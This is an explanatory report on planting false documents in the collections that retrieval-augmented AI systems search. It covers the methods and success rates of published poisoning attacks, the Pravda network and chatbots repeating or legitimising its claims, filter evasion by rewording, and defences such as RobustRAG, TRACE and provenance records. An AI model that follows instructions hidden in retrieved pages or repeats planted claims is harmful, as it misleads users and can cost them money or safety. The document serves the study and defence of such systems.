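Comparing sources works best when most of them were written in good faith. Someone who plants a source chooses which question to target, what false answer to give and often how many pages support it, so the usual signs of reliability can mislead.

This section assumes an attacker who can add or change documents in the collection that a system searches, but cannot change the model, its instructions or the user's question. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists the likely routes: Wikipedia edits and indexed pages on the public web, and shared wikis and documents imported from outside within a company. *RAGuard* (2026) considers only fabricated facts and corrupted reasoning. It excludes related attacks such as slanting opinions, hiding instructions to the model in a page, and flooding the collection with irrelevant text so that good passages drop out of the results.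 A defence against false facts may not stop these attacks, since flooding, for example, involves no false claim that a system could check.

To succeed, a planted text must be retrieved for the intended question, and the model must then rely on it over the other passages and its own memory. If a text reaches the model for 80% of the intended questions and misleads it in half of those cases, it succeeds 40% of the time. Halving both rates would cut its success to 10%, so even an imperfect defence at either stage is useful.

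### Laboratory results since 2024

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the attack systematically in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, when five texts per question were planted among nearly 2.7 million genuine ones. The defences they tried, including rewording the question and screening out improbable text, were not enough. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) then showed that the attack could succeed with one planted text per question.

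These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the exact questions in advance and did not have to get past a search engine refined over years to demote spam. They show that a collection's size alone does not protect it, because retrieval picks out the few texts closest to the question.

Research on defences has lagged behind research on attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 begin by corrupting the collection, but only 4 of the 56 that mainly present defences act at that stage. Another 19 of the 56 address a different problem, leaks of private documents. Few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

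The 2026 experiments are also weaker evidence about current products than their dates suggest. One of the defences below was tested mainly on GPT-3.5, and another on open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Stronger models can still be misled, since GPT-5 repeated a false article in some runs despite reading truthful ones. But an attack's success rate in the laboratory does not measure the share of today's AI answers that attackers control.

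### The Pravda network

Fraudsters already plant documents for money. Reports in 2026 described false customer service numbers on university and government websites. The most disputed political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse-Z cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that found the network was publishing up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

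Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the Russian disinformation network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. A month later, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. On this account, the network influences chatbots through the volume of articles it publishes, which proponents of the account call "LLM grooming".

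Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer another explanation. A data void is a topic on which reliable information is scarce, so a search returns whatever there is. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to narrow prompts, 14 to prompts from NewsGuard's report and 20 to prompts the researchers wrote to match details found only in Pravda stories. Prompts about broad claims that the mainstream press had already debunked produced no Pravda citations.

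They also dispute NewsGuard's 33% figure, objecting that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In an informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), no Pravda site appeared among the sources, and ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims NewsGuard had tested as false.

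The study by Alyukov and colleagues is small, and its average hides differences between chatbots. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, and almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. But the pattern is fairly strong evidence that volume alone didn't displace good coverage where it existed. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because an operator who wanted chatbots to cite him would do well to write about things nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern. Scarce coverage explains where planted pages work but not why somebody published them, and the researchers accept that someone may create a data void on purpose.

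Lawfare describes a second case, in which both explanations, volume and scarcity, apply. Stories from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, spread through so many fringe outlets that they reach ordinary search results, and AI systems that summarise those results then reinforce the stories. The repeated stories fill a gap that no reliable source has filled.

Of the 34 chatbot answers that cited a Pravda site, 4 used it to support a false claim. Only one of the other 30 explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Reporting a disagreement is sensible when both sources have some credibility, but here it gave a propaganda site undeserved credibility.

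### The forged papers at the National Archives

People were planting false documents in trusted collections before web search existed. The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* describes 29 forged papers found in British government files about the Second World War. The historian Martin Allen cited them in three books in support of sensational claims, including that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler.

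Lewis reports in *Writer based books on forged national archive files* that the forgeries entered the files between 2000 and 2005. Allen denied involvement, and prosecutors decided in 2006 not to bring a case, so no court has established who planted them. Lewis counts 12 affected files, while the archive's catalogue lists 14. The difference probably comes from two files whose six suspect papers were never tested in a laboratory. Archivists judged them forgeries because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of the proven ones.

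The forgeries were poor. Someone had added letterheads with a laser printer, some of the language was too modern, and just four typewriters had produced all 29 texts, which supposedly came from several departments. They deceived readers largely because they were in an archive. In *The logic of archival authenticity*, Kastenhofer (2015) explains that readers extend their trust in an archive to everything in it, and that archivists rarely have time to list every item, so an extra sheet can go unnoticed. Archives had also concentrated on preventing theft, and David Thomas, a senior archivist at Kew, admitted that until quite recently they had not defended themselves against people bringing documents in.

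Kastenhofer's other British example is closer to a modern campaign that plants supporting pages. Between 1986 and 1996, John Myatt forged hundreds of paintings and John Drewe sold them. Drewe placed false invoices and letters in art archives, including the Tate's, so that buyers who checked a painting's history would find it confirmed. Checking a second source didn't protect them, because Drewe had planted that source too.

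Outsiders raised the first doubts in the National Archives case. A historian of the period wrote to the archive in October 2004, but a limited examination was inconclusive. Ben Fenton, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, raised the matter again in June 2005, and his newspaper paid for the laboratory tests that exposed the first five papers. Fenton later told the Daily Herald that his concern was "the poisoning of the well", meaning the credibility of the whole archive. A retrieval system faces the same danger if it treats everything on a respected domain as the owner's work.

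### Controlling what enters the collection

The most direct defence is to stop planted documents from getting in. After the forgeries, the National Archives introduced patrols and cameras in its reading rooms and asked readers for proof of identity and address. A company can restrict who adds documents to its private store, and the designer of a public service can limit searches to approved websites.

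Only two of the four defences that Xu and colleagues found at this stage deal with which documents are admitted and where they come from. The other two trace bad answers back to their sources afterwards. Researchers seem to have rarely measured how much admission controls reduce attacks, perhaps because these controls depend more on an organisation's procedures than on an algorithm that can be tested on a standard dataset. Still, they predictably stop an outsider's page on an unapproved site from reaching the model.

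A short list of approved sites excludes most specialist blogs, local newspapers and small firms, which are sometimes the only honest sources on a subject. The system may then be unable to answer the very questions that people need a search for.

Limiting retrieval to approved sources fails when an attacker can add or change documents in one of them. The false PDFs on university websites would pass any rule that admits universities, and an employee can plant a document in the company's own store. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A signature from the purported author, where available, would help to expose a file that someone else planted on a trusted site.

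### Filtering by the features of the text

A filter removes suspicious retrieved passages before the model reads them. Early filters looked for improbable wording. They now work poorly because language models can write false text that is often more fluent than genuine web pages. Xu and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of filters that rely on planted text looking abnormal.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first groups the retrieved passages by meaning, using a different embedding model from the one that retrieved them, and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages whose wording appears tailored to the question. In the third, the model answers the question from memory, and the system drops passages that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update. By default, the third check runs only when the first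 two disagree.

The researchers tested the filter with GPT-3.5 and five planted passages per question.

| Question set | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with it | Accuracy under attack with the filter, compared with an unattacked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 2 points lower |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 6 points lower |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 16 points lower |

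HotpotQA's questions require facts from several pages. The researchers blame its larger loss on the third check, which removed genuine passages the model needed.

An attacker who knows about the filter can reword the planted text. The second check then catches almost nothing, and attacks on Natural Questions succeed 32% of the time. Running the third check on every question reduces this to 15%, but adds 16 to 19 seconds to each answer. The third check also relies on what the model learned in training, so it helps little on subjects the training didn't cover and may reject a true page about a recent change, such as the latest rise in the ETA fee. The researchers have not tested TRIS against attackers who know its exact settings.

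### Answering from each page separately

Aggregation defences limit the influence of any one page instead of trying to recognise a false one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question ten times, each time from a single page. In one version, software extracts the keywords from each answer and gives the model only the common ones for its final answer. Each keyword counts at most once per page, so a planted page adds no more than one to the count, however often it repeats its claim.

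This limit makes it possible to prove that some of RobustRAG's answers will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in one of the ten pages, even if the attacker knows the defence in full. The proof covers 26–36% of the questions in the Natural Questions test, depending on the model and version. With no attack, the method answered 53–62% of the questions correctly, so roughly half of its correct answers are guaranteed. The others may well withstand an attack, but this has not been proven.

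RobustRAG lowered accuracy on short answers by at most 7 points in these tests. The quality of long texts fell more, because a list of common keywords leaves out most of the pages' content. With the keyword version, Llama 2's score for writing biographies fell from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100. Answering also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual.

Questions that combine facts from several pages are harder still, because no single page contains the answer. When Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA with strict majority voting, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. A low attack success rate means little without the accuracy rate, because a system that never answers also never gives the attacker's answer.

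*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead of keywords. The model again answers from each page separately, and the system discards pages that don't address the question. A second model compares every pair of answers (45 pairs for ten pages) and marks those that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked search results. The model writes its final answer from the full text of the chosen pages.

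The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions and its score out of 100 for biographies. In the attacks, the highest-ranked of the ten pages contained hidden instructions to the model. Attacks that used false facts showed similar trends.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
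| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduces ordinary accuracy here, though it requires many more model calls. Its proof shows that the chance of choosing a planted page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the second model seldom misjudges a contradiction. If the second model never misjudged one, the method would work whenever fewer than half the pages were planted.

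*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to internal activations. It measures how each retrieved page shifts the activations of a separate model and removes the pages whose effect differs most from the majority's. Its guarantee also requires fewer than half of the retrieved pages to be planted, and it assumes that honest pages have similar effects and that planted pages have effects that differ from theirs.

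### A count of ten pages

These guarantees are weaker on obscure questions, because honest pages may be a majority of the pages retrieved but a minority of those that answer the question. Suppose a search returns ten pages, including two that an attacker planted and that agree with each other. The honest pages that contain the answer also agree, but if there is only one such page, the planted pages outnumber it.

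| Question | Honest pages with the answer | Honest pages without it | Planted pages | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia | 8 | 0 | 2 | The right answer, 8 to 2 |
| The founding year of a regional museum | 3 | 5 | 2 | The right answer, 3 to 2 |
| The refund line of a small travel agency | 1 | 7 | 2 | The planted answer, 2 to 1 |
| A rumour that no reliable source has covered | 0 | 8 | 2 | The planted answer, unopposed |

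Planted pages make up a fifth of the results in every row, which is within the limit in Shen and colleagues' proof. But for the travel agency, the system discards the seven pages that don't mention the refund line. Two of the remaining three are planted, and they form the largest consistent set. Search rank doesn't help the honest page because the system uses it only to break ties. RAGSentinel's condition that fewer than half the pages be planted also holds, but seven of the eight honest pages give no answer and so can't agree on one.

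Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate answer is possible only when useful honest pages outnumber planted ones, and that otherwise even a person relying on the same pages couldn't do better. In their tests the guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten pages were corrupt. Shen and colleagues report decent accuracy with up to 40% of pages under attack, but they had first removed irrelevant pages from that experiment's dataset. The conditions in the last two rows will usually apply when someone plants pages about small firms or local rumours.

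A simple majority vote can withstand m planted pages only if at least m + 1 honest pages answer the question, which makes at least 2m + 1 answers in total. A system designed to withstand two planted pages should therefore not rely on a vote when fewer than five pages give an answer. Grouping copies first makes it harder for an attacker to win by repetition, but the vote still needs enough honest pages. For the refund line, it is better to check the number on the agency's own website. If that isn't possible, the system should decline to give a number, even though this will sometimes withhold a correct one.

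### Tracing an answer back to its source

Tracing can identify a planted page that gets through. One method, RAGForensics, starts from an answer that someone already suspects and uses a language model to search the retrieved texts for the ones that caused it. This helps clean up a collection after the harm has occurred.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that aims to detect poisoning before the model answers. TRACE estimates how strongly each word in a retrieved text pushes the model towards answering. It looks for influential words or phrases that recur across several texts, then runs a second test on them. If a pattern of influential words persists, it flags the whole set of texts as suspect.

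At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all tests on six small open models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. A more balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary questions. If one question in 1,000 involves planted texts, only about one alarm in 150 would be real at that setting. Automatically discarding the flagged texts would therefore lose many good answers, so an alarm is better treated as a reason for a closer check.

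TRACE also struggles to distinguish a coordinated lie from honest agreement. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, false alarms rose to 39%. A single planted page is unlikely to trigger it, since even the sensitive setting requires a phrase to recur in at least three texts. It also needs access to the model's internals.

Deleting a planted document completely would destroy useful evidence. In 2007 the National Archives moved the forgeries from the files to a separate series, which it labels as non-record material and keeps open to readers. The designer of a retrieval system can likewise remove a planted page from the index but keep a labelled copy to compare with new documents, much as the archivists recognised six more forgeries by their resemblance to the first.

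## Building the checks into a retrieval system and testing them

A retrieval system can use evidence about a document only if the model still has that evidence when it writes its answer, and much of it has usually been lost by then. The invented example below shows where the loss happens.

On 30 November 2026, a town's water company finds bacteria in the supply and publishes a notice telling all residents to boil tap water. On 2 December it publishes version 2 of the notice as a two-page PDF. The first page has the letterhead, the version number and a sentence saying that version 2 replaces version 1 from 3 p.m. that day. The second page lists streets in two columns, "Keep boiling" and "Safe to drink". Mill Lane is under "Safe to drink". On 4 December a resident of Mill Lane asks a chatbot whether she still has to boil her water.

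### Where the evidence disappears

A crawler can save every word of the PDF and still miss most of the information around it. The company's website lists version 2 as current and version 1 as replaced on a separate page, and the PDF's text doesn't include its web address or the time of the crawler's visit. RAND's *Data Provenance* notes that tracking of a document's origin typically begins when a system takes the data in. Tracking should start then because later stages may be unable to recover what the crawler didn't record. Even careful researchers lose material at this stage. Ahmed and colleagues could automatically archive only 39 of the 87 official pages behind their medical questions, and for the rest they kept the address and a note of what had happened.

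At this stage, code should record the address and time, validate any signature, and compute a hash of the file. These tasks have exact answers, and a program will carry them out whatever text the PDF contains. The hash also reveals unannounced changes, such as a new file under the same version number.

Splitting the document then separates the table of streets from the page with the version number. Extraction software may also run the two columns together, which leaves "Mill Lane" in a string of street names with no sign of whether its water is safe. The system should therefore collect the important facts before it splits the document. A model is useful for this because issuers state when a notice applies in too many ways for a fixed pattern to match ("until further notice", "from 3 p.m. today"). Code can then confirm that each extracted number occurs in the document and that no interval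 ends before it begins. Every passage should link to these facts, and every row of the table should keep its column heading.

Ranking can leave out whole documents. Suppose the local newspaper reported version 1 under the headline "Do you have to boil your tap water?" The article could rank first because its headline almost repeats the resident's question, and the table could be left out because a list of street names hardly resembles it. The model would then have no sign that a better document existed. Before shortening the list, the system should look up other versions of each candidate and pick the one that applied on the question's date. Oh and colleagues name two existing systems, VersionRAG and ContextNest, that sort out versions before the model reads anything.

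RAND suggests scoring documents by retrieval measures, by signs of authority such as citation counts and institutional affiliation, and by signals such as topical fit. Adding these into one total would be a mistake. Two of the three groups mostly measure relevance, so a total would count it twice, and a water company's boil-water notice would score badly on citations because nobody cites such notices. A system should keep relevance, authority and validity as separate values, so that a close match in topic can't make up for a notice having expired.

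The last place where information about a source can be lost is the template that turns search results into a prompt. A designer may include only a title and a passage, even though the search tools supply more. Oh and colleagues point out that the web tools Diffbot and Firecrawl both have fields for the time a page was visited, though this doesn't show how often those times reach a model. Because an irrelevant date can mislead a model, the prompt should contain only the facts that bear on the question, worded so that the model doesn't need to calculate anything further.

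### Code, judgement and training

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Establish where a file came from and whether it has changed | Code | The answer is exact, and the text can't influence it |
| Find the validity interval | The model, with code checking the dates | Wording varies, but a date either occurs in the text or doesn't |
| Choose the version for the question's date | Code | It only has to compare dates |
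| Judge whether the issuer has authority on this question | The model, with background that code supplies | It depends on what the user asked |
| Decide whether two documents really conflict | The model | It depends on meaning |
| Decide whether the evidence is strong enough to answer | Code, using costs that the designer sets | The model doesn't know what an error would cost |
| Apply a stated end date and ignore repetition | Training | Every system that uses the model needs these habits |

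Code is predictable and easy to test, but it handles only the cases its author thought of. If the water company announced the all-clear in a video instead of a numbered notice, a rule that looks for version numbers would miss it. A model might recognise the announcement, but it might also give too much weight to a confident tone or to several copies of the old notice.

Training can help even when no metadata has survived, and it adds no extra step to each answer. But a designer who rents a model usually can't retrain it as freely as its developer can, and training can preserve a bad ranking of sources or make a model stop searching too early. Because training is also slow to change, it suits lasting habits much better than facts that may change afterward, such as which newspapers are careful.

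### Obeying a document and believing it

Developers publish guidance on whether their models should obey instructions in retrieved documents and, as a separate matter, whether they should believe the documents' claims.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates whether a model should follow instructions in its sources from whether it should believe those sources. Search results, documents and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and the model must treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should take note of them but follow the user. The model should use good judgement in deciding what to believe. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic also says it might give its models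 more specific guidelines on weighing search results.

When one copy of the model sends out others to do research, Anthropic wants the coordinating copy to treat what they return as information too. This matters for provenance because a research copy's summary of the newspaper article only repeats a report on a superseded notice. Unless the summary includes the facts about the source, the coordinating copy has even less to judge by than if it had read the article itself.

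OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by "authority". Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, and then by guidelines that context can override. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

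OpenAI published a new edition on 29 October 2026 and describes it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two editions and finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk. In the old edition, it was only an example of how a model could come to pursue the wrong goal.

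The word "authority" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a way of deciding which instructions apply, so the ranking concerns authority to give instructions, not authority on a question. The boil-water notice has a great deal of authority on whether the water in Mill Lane is safe, but none over what the model does. The resident can instruct the model but has no special knowledge of the water supply.

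The new edition also has guidance that deals more directly with what a model should believe. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a section on context covers files, tool results and memories of earlier conversations. The model should not use such material merely because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misread it. In one of the section's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if a bill has new bank details. The new account number is a claim, and the user could lose money if the agent wrongly believes it.

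Both companies are firmer about whether models should follow instructions in web pages than about whether models should believe the information there. That is understandable, since a rule against following such instructions has few exceptions, while there is no simple rule for deciding which pages are right. But a model can follow the rule about instructions perfectly and still repeat a false telephone number.

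A model that obeys its prompt can end up trusting the wrong source, for example when the designer has told it to follow a document that turns out to be outdated. A better prompt would have the model prefer a document only if its issuer has authority on the question and the document still applies.

Guidance of this kind describes how a developer intends a model to behave, so a designer still has to test the model. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Actions also need safeguards outside the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every use of a tool against the user's permissions, and that a person approve every payment.

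### A record for each document

The system should store the facts that remain after processing in one short record per document. Six fields are enough for most questions. The table shows them for version 2 of the notice, the newspaper article and a local forum post whose writer has been drinking the water "for days" without harm.

| Field | Company's notice | Newspaper article | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
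| Source | Water company | Local newspaper | Unnamed user |
| Role | Issues and lifts boil-water notices | Reports the company's notice | Describes one person's experience |
| Version | 2, replaces version 1 | Based on version 1 | None |
| Validity interval | From 3 p.m. on 2 December, no end date | 30 November to 3 p.m. on 2 December | Unknown |
| Custody | Fetched from the company's domain, hash unchanged | Fetched from the newspaper's domain | Fetched from the forum |
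| Known copies | None | Two, on other news sites | None |

The system can fill in five of these fields before anyone asks a question, but not role, which depends on what the user wants to know. If the resident had asked how many people fell ill, the water company would have been a poor source and the health authority a good one.

Nothing in the newspaper article shows that its advice lapsed on 2 December, so the system had to work out its validity interval by linking the article to version 1 of the notice and applying the end date that version 2 gives for version 1. Such a link makes an old article much safer to use.

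The system should store the hash, the full address and the exact time of each visit, but give the model only a note that code has written from this record. The note for the notice could read "Issued by the water supplier. In force on the date of the question. Replaces version 1." The note for the article could read "Based on version 1, which lapsed on 2 December." The model then doesn't have to compare the dates, because code has already done so. The note should have its own field, as a validator's findings do.

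Before it answers, the system has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose the designer judges that a wrong all-clear does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good. The threshold is then 50 divided by 51, or 98%. Suppose also that, after a scare like this one, the company withdraws the all-clear for a street at a rate of 2% a day. A two-day-old copy of the notice is still right with probability exp(−0.04), or 96%, which is below the threshold. The system therefore opens the company's website again, finds that version 2 is still the current notice, and can count the notice's age from that moment. Its answer might read:

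> No, you can stop boiling your water. The water company declared Mill Lane's water safe from 3 p.m. on 2 December, and that notice is still current on its website. People on some other streets still have to boil theirs. You may see a newspaper article saying the whole town must boil its water, but it is based on an earlier notice.

The answer leaves out the forum post. Drinking the water for a few days without falling ill is weak evidence that it is safe, and mentioning the post would suggest that the answer relied partly on it. The answer gives the article a sentence because the resident may well have read it.

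If the website had been unavailable, the system should instead have told her that the last notice it could find lists Mill Lane as safe, but that she should keep boiling her water until she has checked with the company. Boiling water unnecessarily is a small inconvenience, so a 4% doubt is enough to change the advice.

### Matched pairs

To test whether a model uses such records properly, a designer can give it the same text twice, changing one field of the record the second time. If the answer changes more than chance variation between runs can explain, the field caused the change. A test should include both fields that should affect the answer and fields that shouldn't.

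| Field that changes | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The end date, from after the question's date to before it | Stop relying on the document |
| The issuer, from the water company to a shop that sells bottled water | Give the document much less weight |
| The collection date, by one day | Keep the same answer |
| A label such as "verified" that names no verifier | Keep the same answer |
| The number of identical copies, from one to five | Keep the same answer |

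A model that passes only the first two may be reacting to every field, while one that passes only the last three may be ignoring them all.

Adding a field can also affect accuracy, even when the field contains no information. In two of the five open models that Oh and colleagues tested, accuracy clearly fell when they added collection-date fields that contained only the word "unknown", along with an explanation of what the fields meant. A good test therefore includes one version with the field empty and another without it.

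The rest of the protocol deals with other ways in which a result can mislead.

The model should first answer every question without retrieved documents, because the flip rate counts only answers that were right to begin with. On a multiple-choice test, some of those right answers will be lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses between two options on the other 40. It will get about 80 right, 20 of them by luck. If misleading documents change all 20 lucky guesses and nothing else, the flip rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, even though the model kept every answer it knew. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, removes most of the lucky guesses.

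When a test gives the model two documents, each should come first in half the trials so that any bias toward the first document cancels out.

Each misleading document in the test set should be matched with a valid one in the same format that supports the right answer. Otherwise, a model that ignores all documents gets a perfect score. The valid documents should also cover questions that the model answers incorrectly without retrieval, since retrieval is meant to fix those errors.

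Tests should include free answers as well as fixed options. Fixed options are easy to score, but they may rule out the best response, such as describing the disagreement. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their test of conflicting tables, Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59% when the tables named no sources and 46% when they did. Qwen2.5 7B gave it only 2% and 3%. A test with two options would have hidden this difference. Adding the option had little effect on the ranking of sources, which stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

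Pages and the right answers to questions change over time. Ahmed and colleagues ran all their experiments on one fixed version of their questions and documents, and they plan to put later changes in new versions. This lets developers compare this month's model with last month's on the same material.

A designer should also run the test on the whole system. TechRepublic recommends testing retrieval, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model. For the boil-water notice, this means putting both versions on a test website and letting the crawler find them. If the system gets the answer wrong but the same model gets it right from a manually written record, the fault is in a stage before the model, so a better model won't fix it.

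### Checking the grader

Free answers need a grader, which is often another language model, and the grader needs testing too. Ahmed and colleagues had two doctoral students label 200 answers as current, outdated or unclear, without seeing each other's labels. They agreed on 76%. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

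The reported kappa of 0.62 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. Another person settled the 48 disagreements, and the automatic grader then matched the final labels 92.5% of the time. A second automatic grader from a different family of models agreed with the first even more closely, with a kappa of 0.93 on 840 medical answers. This suggests the grading is consistent, but two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with people.

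An accuracy of 92.5% is good enough to measure large effects but not small ones. Suppose the grader mislabels 7.5% of right answers as wrong and 7.5% of wrong answers as right. If the true flip rate is 40%, the measured rate will be about 41.5%. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will be about 12%, more than twice the real figure. When flips are rare, a person should read every one.

Automatic word matching can mark a correct answer wrong. Oh and colleagues compared each answer with a list of accepted forms, so that "Manchester United FC" could count as "Manchester United". A longer answer that names both the old team and the new one still fails this comparison, even if it explains the change correctly. They therefore also counted the answers that contained only the outdated name, which is a better measure of how often a model was misled.

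### How many questions a test needs

If a misleading document overturns 40 of 100 correct answers, the flip rate is 40%, but another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Ahmed and colleagues use the Wilson interval. For a rate p measured on n questions, with z = 1.96, it is

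(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p at 0.4 and n at 100, the numerator is 0.419 ± 0.098 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from 30.9% to 49.8%.

| Flips | Questions answered correctly without retrieval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 23–59% |
| 40 | 100 | 31–50% |
| 160 | 400 | 35–45% |
| 400 | 1,000 | 37–43% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many questions. Only questions that the model answers correctly on its own count towards the sample size, so a model that gets 80% right must be given 125 questions to yield 100 usable ones. If the sample is only 20 correct answers and 2 of them flip, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Ahmed and colleagues therefore treat GPT-5.5's results outside medicine, which come from smaller samples, as stress tests rather than estimates of how common the problem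 is.

Matched pairs need fewer questions, but only if the tester compares the two versions question by question. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers flip when a record has no end date, and 30 flip when it has one. The separate intervals, 31–50% and 22–40%, overlap, but the comparison depends on how many questions flipped in only one version. If 12 flipped only without the end date and 2 only with it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 1.3% of the time, and the end date very probably helps. If the numbers were 30 and 20, which give the same totals, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

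These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions of the same type often aren't. Oh and colleagues used 595 Wikipedia pages, but the questions covered only 113 kinds of fact, such as which team a player belongs to. For the model Phi-4, swapping the collection dates cut accuracy by 47.3 points, with an interval from 32.0 to 62.2. If all 595 pages had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 5 points either side. A designer with a limited budget should therefore add new kinds of questions before adding more of the same. Running each of 100 questions ten times reduces random variation in the answers, but it isn't equivalent to testing 1,000 different questions.

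Testing many fields also produces false alarms. If 20 fields have no effect, on average one will still appear significant at the 5% level. Schuster and colleagues guarded against this with a stricter threshold for multiple comparisons and reported only effects that were significant in at least 10 of their 13 models.

### Believing too much and believing too little

A single accuracy score can make opposite faults look the same. Suppose a test has 100 misleading documents, on questions that the model answers correctly without them, and 100 valid documents, on questions that it otherwise gets wrong. The last column shows how often each of three imaginary systems would be right on such questions if only 5% of the documents were misleading.

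| System | Right with misleading documents | Right with valid documents | Score on the test | Score if 5% are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes almost everything | 5% | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Believes almost nothing | 95% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Distinguishes fairly well | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first two systems have the same score on the test, although one accepts documents too readily and the other rejects them too readily. When the test contains few misleading documents, the system that accepts almost every document scores highest, but it fails nearly every time a document is wrong. A designer who chose by that score would pick the system easiest to attack.

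Which system is best depends on how much harm each error does. In 100 answers with 5 misleading documents, the credulous system is misled 4.75 times and misses 4.75 corrections. The system that distinguishes fairly well is misled once but misses 19 corrections. This second system is better only if being misled does more than 3.8 times as much harm as missing a correction, which is likely for payments and drug doses but unlikely for film trivia.

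A test should therefore report both rates, with an interval for each. A simple measure of discernment is the share of valid documents that a system accepts minus the share of misleading ones it accepts. Both extreme systems score 0, and the third scores 60 points. The test should also report abstentions separately. The formula that Ahmed and colleagues use counts any answer other than the correct one as a failure, so declining to answer counts the same as giving outdated advice. For the resident of Mill Lane, a chatbot that says it doesn't know and gives her the water company's number is much better than one that wrongly tells her the water is safe.
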